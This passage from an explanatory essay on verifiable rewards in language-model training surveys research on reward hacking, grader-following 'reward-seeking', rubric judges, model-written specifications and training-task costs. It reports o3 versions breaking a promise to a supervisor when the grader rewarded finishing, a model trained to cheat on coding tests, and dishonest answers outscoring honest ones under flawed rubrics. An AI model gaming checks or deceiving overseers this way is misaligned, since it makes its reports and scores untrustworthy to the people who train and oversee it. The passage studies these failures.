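The Qwen team concludes from this and other experiments that no fixed reward can stay effective as models become more capable, so verifiers have to improve along with them. It cites Skalse and colleagues in calling reward hacking an inevitable result of continued training on an imperfect objective, but their theorem shows only that hacking is possible. The conclusion is also too broad for tasks with a sufficient specification. The two-line statement of the Riemann hypothesis would remain a good reward however capable the model became, as long as the proof checker had no exploitable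 faults. The team's conclusion is much more plausible for most software, where a verifier covers only part of what users want.

### Models that follow the grader

In the three-group example, each gap is specific to one check. A model could also learn a more general strategy of working out what any check rewards and doing that. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026), a study by Apollo Research and OpenAI, calls this reward-seeking. It measures how much a model's behaviour depends on its beliefs about what the grader (the study's word for the verifier) rewards.

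Reward-seeking is hard to measure because a model that follows the grader behaves just like one that follows its developers whenever both call for the same behaviour. Højmark and colleagues therefore gave models false beliefs that set the two against each other. They trained one copy of a model on thousands of invented documents in which the grader preferred one style of code and users preferred another, and a second copy on documents with the preferences reversed. If the model follows the grader, each copy should write in the style its documents said the grader preferred. The researchers used documents instead of stating the preferences in the prompt because a capable model might have recognised such a prompt as a test.

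The researchers applied the method to four stages of an OpenAI o3 training run that included no safety training. On average across 14 coding tests, later versions sided more with the grader against users, OpenAI's leadership and a fictional European law. Their choices changed much less in conflicts that didn't involve the grader, such as users against leadership, so they had not just become more responsive to anything they learned from documents.

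Højmark and colleagues then tested honesty by making the model promise a supervisor not to use a tool it needed to finish the task. The table shows how often it broke the promise.

| Version of o3 | Grader rewards finishing the task | Grader rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% |
| Late | 87% | 9% |

In each case, the documents attributed the opposite preference to OpenAI's leadership. Before training on any documents, the late version already broke the promise at a rate close to that 87 percent. It was mostly honest only when it had learned that the grader rewarded honesty.

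Models that had learned to exploit tests were also more reward-seeking. Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, had trained a version of OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b that cheated on coding tasks. On short Python exercises, changing which style the grader preferred shifted the original model's choices by 33 percentage points and the cheating model's by 86. For a second model, Kimi K2.5, the shift rose from 2 to 15 points. The invented documents didn't mention the exploits from training, so the models had probably learned something broader than those exploits.

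This strengthens the case for the completeness premise. In the three-group example, very few attempts use a new check's gap at first. But a model that has learned to look for what the grader rewards may use gaps far more often from the start, even in checks it was not trained on. As Højmark and colleagues point out, adding more tasks may not fix this, because a model that correctly predicts what the grader will reward scores just as well as one that does what its developers want.

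The evidence comes from only one training run of one family of models, mostly on short programming tasks, and the increase was smaller and less certain in some tests than in others. Training on the documents might also have changed the models in ways nobody intended. But cheating has continued in newer models. Højmark and colleagues cite METR's 2026 evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, which had the highest rate of detected cheating of any public model that METR had tested with the same agent software.

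### Repairing a check or completing it

Even so, a trainer doesn't have to close every gap in advance. A gap matters only if the model finds it and using it earns more reward than doing the task properly. In the three-group example, ordinary wrong attempts also pass an imperfect check 10 percent of the time, but training nearly eliminates them even though nobody fixes the check.

Suppose the trainer has people inspect 200 random passing attempts at s = 50. At five minutes per attempt, this takes about 17 hours, and about eight of the attempts will use the gap. If the trainer repairs the check so that attempts using the gap pass only 10 percent of the time, their share of all attempts falls from 3.9 percent to about one in 120,000 within another ten units of training. Even at s = 200, when only 1.3 percent of attempts are right, the same repair would raise the share of right attempts above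 98 percent in the same amount of training. In this simple case, repairing the check takes far less work than completing it, and a late repair is still useful.

A proof in *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) gives this approach some theoretical support. It shows that, under the paper's assumptions, the policy that scores highest on the repaired reward does at least as well as the reference policy on the true reward. This guarantee is modest, since a trainer wants a model that is better than the one they started with.

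Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also model people who can revise an incomplete objective at regular intervals, each time choosing the features where a little more would currently do them the most good for the resources it takes. They prove that each revision leads to a real improvement until the most valuable features are equally worth improving, provided the system wastes no resources and changes the world slowly compared with how often people intervene. If the system also leaves the unmentioned features alone, revisions that mention only two features at a time eventually lead to the best possible result.

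So an objective can work without ever being complete, as long as people keep repairing it. They have to notice when something is going wrong, and keep track of every feature they care about, including those the current objective leaves out, so that they know what to add next. If the system wastes resources in the worst possible way, it can do more harm than good before the first revision, and the safest choice is to switch it off immediately.

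Repair also gets harder as training continues. Closing a gap that one attempt in a thousand exploits leaves open the gap that one in a million exploits, and exploiting that gap becomes common later in training. There may be many more rare gaps than common ones, so each extension of training could need more repairs than the last. A reward-seeking model would also find the rare gaps sooner. A few repairs may be enough for a fixed amount of training, but the completeness premise becomes more accurate as training gets longer.

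Adding rules to a verifier doesn't always improve it. The Qwen team tried a series of instructions for a model that judged whole software projects, and measured how often it picked the best of up to four versions. The rate rose from 57.9 to 67.4 percent as the team corrected specific mistakes, such as testing individual functions but not the project as a whole. It fell to 59.6 percent when the team added long lists of prohibited commands and further procedures. The fall is weak evidence because it amounts to only about eight of the 104 projects, but it suggests that a more detailed specification can be harder for a model to apply.

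Neither the Qwen team nor Tan reports how many hours people spent finding and fixing weak checks, so we can't directly compare that labour with the labour of writing complete ones. In both projects a model did much of the searching. The Qwen team's reviewing agent looked for new shortcuts, and Claude rated the 2,334 Dafny tasks, so people had far less to read than if they had reviewed every attempt and task themselves.

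## Whether models can write the specifications, and how far one specification goes

The payment premise is that people have to write the specifications and have to write a new one for each system. Neither part is literally true, since models already write some specifications and developers already reuse the same check many times. The question is how much work that leaves for people.

### Training a model to write specifications

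If a model is rewarded whenever a verifier proves that a program meets the model's specification, it can write "any output is acceptable" and earn the reward every time. *SpecRL* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) therefore also tested whether the specification rules out wrong outputs. It used Dafny, the language with a built-in verifier from the previous section. In each task, the model was given a finished program and had to write its specification, along with the intermediate facts the verifier needs for its proof.

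One of their example programs returns the largest number in a list, or −1 if the list is empty. To build tests for such a program, a language model proposed inputs, and the researchers ran the program on them to get the true outputs. The model then suggested wrong outputs that a careless specification might allow. The table shows four of these wrong outputs for two possible specifications. The weak one requires only that the result for a non-empty list be at least as large as every number in the list. The stronger one also requires the result to be in the list.

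| Input | True output | Wrong output | Weak specification | Stronger specification |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3, 1, 4, 1, 5 | 5 | 14 | accepts | rejects |
| 3, 1, 4, 1, 5 | 5 | 100 | accepts | rejects |
| 3, 1, 4, 1, 5 | 5 | 3 | rejects | rejects |
| empty list | −1 | 99 | accepts | accepts |

The reward has four stages, and a specification that fails at one stage earns nothing for the later ones:

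1. 0.05 if the model's response contains a Dafny file that software can extract.
2. Another 0.15 if the file compiles.
3. Another 0.30 if the verifier proves that the program meets the specification.
4. Up to 0.50 more, in proportion to the share of wrong outputs that the specification rejects.

With these four tests, the reward is 0.625 for the weak specification and 0.875 for the stronger one. Adding the rule about empty lists would raise the reward to 1. The model gets 0 if it changes the program, tells the verifier to assume something without proof, or writes a trivial specification.

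Huang and colleagues removed parts of the reward to see what each contributed. They trained a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model with each version of the reward and tested it on 232 longer programs. The last column includes specifications that the verifier couldn't confirm, so its figures can be much higher than the share that passed verification.

| Reward | Specifications verified | Wrong outputs rejected |
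|---|---|---|
| No reinforcement learning | 1.72% | 17.80% |
| All four stages | 4.42% | 22.24% |
| Without the tests | less than 4.42% | 19.11% |
| Without verification | less than 1.72% | 29.42% |

Without the tests, little pushed the model to make its specifications stricter. When verification was removed instead, a specification that rejected every output, including the correct ones, could get full marks on the tests, and the model made its specifications so strict that the programs often no longer provably met them.

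The trained models sometimes improved on the specifications that came with the programs. For example, one program searches a list for a name and reports whether the name is there. The original specification required the name to be in the list whenever the program reported success, but it didn't restrict when the program could report failure, so a program that always reported failure would have met it. This specification rejected only two of eight wrong outputs. A model trained with the four-stage reward wrote one that rejected all eight.

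Most attempts still failed. The best of the trained models, with 7 billion parameters, wrote a specification that passed verification in 10.4 percent of single attempts, and OpenAI's much larger GPT-5.1 did so in 11.1 percent. The agents that specified and verified the functions of the xv6 kernel showed that newer systems can do far more.

Building 58,256 tests for 5,002 programs cost about $250 in fees, or five cents per program. The outputs treated as correct came from running the programs, so if a program has a bug, the best-scoring specification describes the buggy behaviour. The method therefore needs a working system to start from, much as replication training does. It is useful for documenting or maintaining software, but a trainer can't use it to specify what a new program should do.

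Models can also write specifications from ordinary-language descriptions. *Intent Formalization* (Lahiri, 2026) reports that specifications written this way caught one in eight of the real bugs in a benchmark of large Java projects, including some that Daikon missed. These specifications are partial, but people can use them without writing any logic.

### Rubrics and model judges

For tasks such as answering a medical question, developers often use a rubric, a list of criteria that a good answer should meet. A model judges whether the answer meets each criterion, and the reward is the weighted share of criteria met. Because the reward depends on a model's judgement, it isn't verifiable in the strict sense. According to SemiAnalysis, people still wrote most rubrics in January 2026, although some companies were trying to have models write them.

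Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, measured how often such judges make mistakes. They used automatically generated rubrics to train a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on medical and science questions. A panel of three stronger models from different companies provided the reference verdicts. The percentages in the table are shares of all the judge's decisions.

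| Judge | Subject | Agreed with the panel | Wrongly gave credit | Wrongly refused credit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | Medicine | 82.9% | 10.3% | 6.8% |
| GPT-4o-mini | Science | 75.8% | 19.8% | 4.4% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | Medicine | 92.1% | 4.8% | 3.2% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | Science | 92.1% | 5.5% | 2.4% |

These rates describe answers from before training, and training made the weaker judge's mistakes matter more. Mahmoud and colleagues looked at the criteria that the judge newly marked as satisfied in every 25 steps of training. In medicine, the share of these that the whole panel rejected rose from 39 to 65 percent with GPT-4o-mini as the judge, and stayed between 15 and 21 percent with GPT-OSS-120B. Both judges made the same kinds of mistakes, such as giving full credit when an answer covered only one of two required points.

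Better judging didn't make up for what the rubrics left out. Mahmoud and colleagues asked the panel to compare medical answers from before and after training with GPT-OSS-120B. The panel preferred the trained model on 85.8 percent of questions when it used the rubrics, but preferred the original model on 78.4 percent when it judged overall quality without them. On a seven-point scale, the trained model's answers were 1.07 points more complete but 0.85 points less accurate and 2.91 points less concise.

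A likely reason is that 90.2 percent of the rubrics' weight rewarded the presence of something, such as a fact or a disclaimer, and only 8.6 percent rewarded correctness or the absence of a fault. A model can score higher by adding material, some of which will be wrong. *Rubrics as Rewards* (2025) suggests that models find it hard to write criteria about pitfalls because they have to predict how an answer will go wrong. People also have some of this trouble. In HealthBench, a set of health conversations with rubrics written by doctors, 76.1 percent of the weight rewards the presence of something.

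This result supports the completeness premise, but it depends on the panel's judgement. When the panel applied individual criteria, it agreed with human experts about as well as the experts agree with each other, but that doesn't establish how well it judges overall quality. Mahmoud and colleagues also trained each version only once, and note that they haven't proved the weighting caused the decline.

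In *ClinAlign*, Lyu, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested whether a model learns more when people correct the rubrics used to train it. They trained copies of a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model on the same 7,034 medical questions with three different sets of rubrics. GPT-5.1 drafted the first set, and doctors corrected and extended those drafts to make the second. The researchers then worked with doctors to condense the recurring ideas into 119 general principles, from which GPT-5.1 wrote the third set. They also used the principles to write rubrics for 16,872 further questions, without doctors having to check each one.

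| Rubrics used in training | HealthBench, hard questions | HealthBench, all questions | Medical safety and ethics |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5.2 | 40.6 | 66.1 |
| Model's drafts | 21.2 | 46.9 | 85.3 |
| Doctors' corrections | 22.9 | 51.0 | 81.7 |
| Written from principles | 24.4 | 51.1 | 80.7 |
| Written from principles, more questions | 27.2 | 52.9 | 87.2 |

The drafts alone produced 90 percent of the improvement that the corrected rubrics produced on the hard questions, and about 60 percent on the full set. On safety and ethics, the drafts did better than the corrected rubrics. So the model could do most of the writing. But the drafts still relied on human work, because GPT-5.1 had been shown which of two answers to each question at least two of three doctors preferred. The doctors agreed unanimously in only 55.2 percent of cases, which suggests that no rubric could have satisfied all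 of them.

The doctors spent 632 hours on the 7,034 questions and earned $15,172.80, or $2.16 per question. That is a small price for medical expertise, and reusing the principles spreads part of the cost over more than three times as many questions. Lyu and colleagues don't say whether the hours include the work on the principles.

Other researchers have used model-written rubrics to reduce the number of answers people have to supply. In *Generating Data-Driven Reasoning Rubrics for Domain-Adaptive Reward Modeling*, Weir, Sanders and colleagues (2026) gave a model failed solutions along with the right answers and had it list the errors. A judge then used the list to score new solutions. Training with this judge came close to the results of training with verifiable rewards, using as few as a fifth of the known answers.

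A rubric can also be useful when it often disagrees with the check it replaces. *Before the Rollout Ends* (Yao, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) used rubrics to score coding agents partway through a task. When pairs of attempts were compared, the rubric scores agreed with the eventual test results only about 60 to 65 percent of the time, where guessing would give 50 percent. Even so, a model trained on the rubric scores solved 51.6 percent of new tasks, compared with 49.7 percent for one trained on test results. The difference is small, but it fits the earlier finding that a model can learn from a check that is wrong quite often. The rubrics still depended on tests, because a model had written them by comparing earlier attempts that passed with ones that failed.

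### Who checks the specification

When a model turns a user's request into a specification, someone has to check that the specification is right. Another model could compare it with a second, more detailed specification, but then somebody would have to check that one. Lahiri says the specification has no oracle except the user. *Validating Autoformalized Specifications via Contrapuntal Languages* (2026) reaches the same conclusion from a definition. A formal specification is correct if it allows exactly the behaviours the user intends, and software can't check this because only the user knows which behaviours those are. *Towards Formal Verification of LLM-Generated Code from Natural Language Prompts* (2025) therefore argues that the user must check the specification, and calls this "not a design choice but rather a property of the problem".

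The problem affects rubrics as well. In *ImpossibleRubrics*, Qin, Xie and colleagues (2026) had models write rubrics for questions that the supplied evidence couldn't answer. One task required a single figure for the probability that the drug ivermectin prevents certain outcomes of COVID-19. The evidence included no trials on preventing infection, so the honest answer was that nobody could derive such a figure from it. A rubric written by Anthropic's Claude Sonnet gave full credit for 0.0 percent on that point, as though the lack of trials meant the drug had no effect. An answer that exploited this mistake scored 100 out of 100, and the honest answer scored 36.

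Qin and colleagues tested rubrics written by eleven models on 150 such tasks. Depending on the model, a dishonest answer scored at least as well as the honest one on 8 to 26 percent of tasks. They judged dishonesty using a certificate for each task, which listed what an answer could and couldn't claim. On 45 especially hard tasks, rubrics that followed the certificates were never exploited, but the best model's rubrics failed 36 percent of the time.

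The certificates needed checking too. An early one accepted the confident answer that vitamin D doesn't reduce mortality, although the evidence was too weak to say so. Qin and colleagues corrected it, and one of them eventually read all 169 certificates. The final verdicts also depended on the model that applied the certificates. When the researchers changed only that model's setup, the measured failure rate for one set of 45 rubrics rose from 33 percent to 76 percent in one version and 67 percent in another, and adding another checker would not have settled which figure was right.

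In practice, the chain of checks ends when somebody compares a result with what they want. They can do this by reading the specification, but that is unreliable. Lahiri describes a Dafny specification for finding the elements that two lists share. It required every element of the result to be in both lists and forbade repeats, and expert reviewers had labelled it strong. But it didn't require the result to contain all the shared elements, so an empty list always satisfied it. An automatic method found the gap by replacing the right outputs in some tests with wrong ones and checking whether the specification rejected them, much as *SpecRL* does.

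Concrete examples are usually easier to judge. Lahiri describes TiCoder, a tool that has a language model write several programs for the same request and looks for inputs on which their outputs differ. A request to remove duplicates from 1, 2, 3, 2, 4 could mean keeping one 2, which gives 1, 2, 3, 4, or removing both, which gives 1, 3, 4. TiCoder shows the user one of these outputs to accept or reject, then discards the programs that don't fit the answer. In a small study using benchmark problems, 15 professional developers judged AI-written code correctly 84 percent of the time with the tool and 40 percent without it.

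If a model proposes 1,000 programs that all behave differently, and each answer from the user rules out half of those remaining, ten answers are enough to find the right one. The user doesn't have to write a rule, or even be able to state one. But the right program has to be among the 1,000. If every candidate treats "Ann Lee" and "ann lee" as two guests, the tool won't ask about them, because the question wouldn't distinguish between candidates. The user also has to know the answers, which isn't possible for the program that predicts how a bridge will sway. Where a client has no settled view, as Dodds finds with many systems, the client has to form one to answer the questions, and this is still specifying, though it may take only a minute.

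In *RLAC*, Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained an AI critic to search for flaws, much as Christiano had proposed. One model wrote a short biography, and the critic picked out a claim that was likely to be wrong. Software compared that claim with Wikipedia. If the claim was false, the critic earned the reward, and otherwise the writer did. For eight-sentence biographies by an 8-billion-parameter Qwen model, this took 76,800 checks, compared with 438,949 for a method that checked every claim. Slightly more of the claims were also correct, 88.9 percent against 86.7 percent.

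The critic greatly reduced the number of checks, but each check needed a trustworthy source. Wikipedia's editors had already provided one for other reasons. A person would have to give the verdict for a preference that nobody has recorded.

People also judge an AI system's output when they use a product. A programmer who undoes the system's edit shows that the edit was wrong, without specifying anything. Barber and Denain report in a post for Epoch AI that companies such as Cursor, which makes a coding tool, can build training tasks from their users' data. This spreads the work over many people who already check the results for their own purposes. But it only captures faults that users notice, so it would miss most security holes.

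### Learning the reward from comparisons

In 2017 Paul Christiano, Jan Leike and four colleagues tried to avoid written specifications altogether by training a reward model on people's comparisons. This is the basis of reinforcement learning from human feedback, which the first section described. In its usual form, the reward model gives each answer a score r, and training adjusts the scores so that the formula

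P(people prefer A to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(r(B) − r(A)))

matches the choices people made. If A scores two points higher than B, the model predicts that people will prefer A 88 percent of the time. The people never have to explain their choices.

The person's preferences end the regress here too, but only for the pairs that people compared. Wu and colleagues point out that the scores can become unreliable when training leads to answers unlike those in the comparisons. Developers often respond by penalising drift from the starting model, which also limits how much the model can learn. The comparisons are therefore a partial specification, and its gaps may be hard to find because nobody wrote the rules down.

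The method is now used mainly for open-ended conversation, according to Yin, Fu and colleagues (2026) in *Where and What to Reward?*. Developers usually collect a large set of comparisons once and then reuse the resulting reward model. Yin and colleagues downloaded a reward model that somebody else had trained and used it to train several models. People did the work of specifying the behaviour, but they didn't have to repeat it for each model.

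### What training tasks cost

A task with an automatic check can also serve many training runs. Barber and Denain gathered prices in early 2026 by interviewing 18 people at AI laboratories and companies that build training environments. Most tasks cost between $200 and $2,000, though a few especially complex software tasks cost $20,000. A simulated website costs about $20,000. A good replica of a complicated product such as Slack can cost around $300,000, but it may support hundreds of tasks.

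At an assumed rate of $100 an hour, $200 to $2,000 would pay for 2 to 20 hours of work. A skilled person could probably do many of these tasks in that time. So the cost premise may be roughly right for a single task, and any saving has to come from using the task more than once.

Erdil, Barnett and Besiroglu (2025), in *Cheap RL tasks will waste compute*, estimated how often that happens. They assumed that a model attempts each task 64 times in a training run and that a laboratory uses the task in five runs, including research runs, for a total of 320 attempts. They expected each attempt to produce about 500,000 tokens, the word fragments that models read and write. At $15 per million tokens, each attempt costs $7.50, or $2,400 over the task's lifetime. Dividing the prices from Barber and Denain by the number of attempts gives the cost per use of the check. The figures for websites assume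 200 tasks per site and exclude the cost of writing those tasks.

| What the laboratory buys | Price | Attempts | Price per attempt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple task | $200 | 320 | $0.63 |
| Harder task | $2,000 | 320 | $6.25 |
| Unusually complex software task | $20,000 | 320 | $62.50 |
| Simulated website | $20,000 | 64,000 | $0.31 |
| Replica of a complicated product | $300,000 | 64,000 | $4.69 |

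Except for the unusually complex tasks, the check costs less per attempt than the computing. Paying a person $100 an hour to judge every attempt for five minutes would cost $8.33 per attempt, or about $2,700 for all 320. So an automatic check saves a lot if it costs $200, but only a little if it costs $2,000.

These figures are prices, which include the sellers' profits, rather than hours of work. Some of the work may serve more models than the table suggests. Laboratories pay four to five times as much for exclusive access, so sellers probably expect to sell a non-exclusive task to several customers. But the estimate of five runs comes from a company that sells training tasks and used it to argue that laboratories should pay more for them. The company predicted that laboratories would soon spend a few thousand dollars per task, more than most of the prices Barber and Denain reported a few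 months later.

Tasks also become less useful as models improve. One person told Barber and Denain that a laboratory might discard a task once the model succeeds about 70 percent of the time, because the model has little left to learn from it. People or other models then have to produce harder tasks, so a check can't be used for every future generation of models. A simulated website stays useful longer than the tasks on it, because a developer can write new tasks for the same site. SemiAnalysis reports that OpenAI had bought hundreds of such sites and that laboratories keep them for future models.

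Much of the price goes towards quality. The people Barber and Denain interviewed said that preventing reward hacking takes many rounds of revision, and that managing the contractors was harder than finding them. One worried that contractors might secretly be using language models to do the work. Buyers evidently didn't trust the models to do it well enough; if they had, they would have had less reason to pay contractors.

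Existing software is a cheaper source of tasks. SemiAnalysis describes SWE-rebench, which started with about 450,000 programmers' changes to public projects. It kept changes that came with new or modified tests, and automatically confirmed that at least one test failed before the change and passed after it. This left 21,336 tasks. Another project, SWE-smith, uses models to put bugs into working code and keeps the bugs that make an existing test fail. In both cases, programmers had already written the tests to protect their own software, so nobody had to write them for training.

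The number of training attempts isn't the best measure of a task's value, because a laboratory has no use for 320 fixes to the same bug. Suppose a laboratory buys 10,000 tasks at $2,000 each, and the trained model later handles a billion requests. The tasks then cost $20 million, or two cents per request. Spreading the cost this way is fair only if the tasks improve the model's work on requests for which nobody specified how to check the result.

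### Tasks that nobody specified

Yin and colleagues tested this by training copies of the same 4-billion-parameter Qwen model on 5,000 questions each. Some copies trained on questions with stored answers, and others on open-ended chat questions with a learned reward. All the copies then took the same tests. AlpacaEval and Arena-Hard measure how often another model prefers the copy's answers to open-ended questions over those of a fixed competitor. (AlpacaEval also adjusts for length, since judges tend to like long answers.)

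| Training | Mathematics (MATH-500) | Programming (HumanEval) | AlpacaEval | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 71.6% | 58.5% | 4.3% | 26.5% |
| Mathematics, answers checked | 79.8% | 82.9% | 29.9% | 64.2% |
| Many subjects, answers checked | 77.6% | 84.2% | 35.1% | 65.9% |
| Chat, learned reward | 79.2% | 82.3% | 61.2% | 79.4% |
| Half mathematics, half chat, each with its own reward | 81.0% | 81.7% | 46.5% | 76.3% |

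Training on mathematics raised the programming score by 24 percentage points, although almost none of the training questions involved programming. It also raised the AlpacaEval score 45 percent as much as training on chat did, and the Arena-Hard score 71 percent as much. The model trained on mathematics was given no specification of a good conversation, and the check covered only the final answer to each problem.

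Some of this improvement may have little to do with mathematics. The starting model had not been trained to act as an assistant, so almost any training that rewards sensible answers might improve its conversation. Training a copy with random rewards, as in the experiments described earlier, would have helped to measure this. The learned reward never used a stored answer, yet it improved mathematics almost as much as checking the answers did. This also suggests that both kinds of training brought out abilities the model already had. For the payment premise, though, it doesn't matter where an ability came from if nobody has to specify a check to get it.

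Other results on transfer are mixed. The model that Lyu and colleagues trained only on medical rubrics raised its creative writing score from 13.2 to 61.3 with the largest set of questions, but its medical reasoning improved by only 5.5 points. *Autorubric* (2026) describes a model trained on four-fifths of a set of 402 instruction-following prompts, with the rest held back for testing. Each prompt had about seven expert-written criteria, and the model judge cost only about $12 for the whole run. The trained model did slightly better on a different instruction-following test, but the improvement was not statistically significant. One founder told Barber and Denain that mathematics tasks are easy to make but transfer less well than others.

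Training on more questions with checkable answers may not close the gap in conversational ability. Yin and colleagues also tested General-Reasoner, which other researchers trained from the same starting model on 230,000 questions with checked answers, 46 times as many as Yin and colleagues used. It scored 30.3 percent on AlpacaEval and 65.0 percent on Arena-Hard, about the same as the copy trained on 5,000 mathematics problems. Replacing the answer check with a learned reward on the multi-subject questions raised the AlpacaEval score from 35.1 to 47.8 percent, without adding any questions or stored answers.
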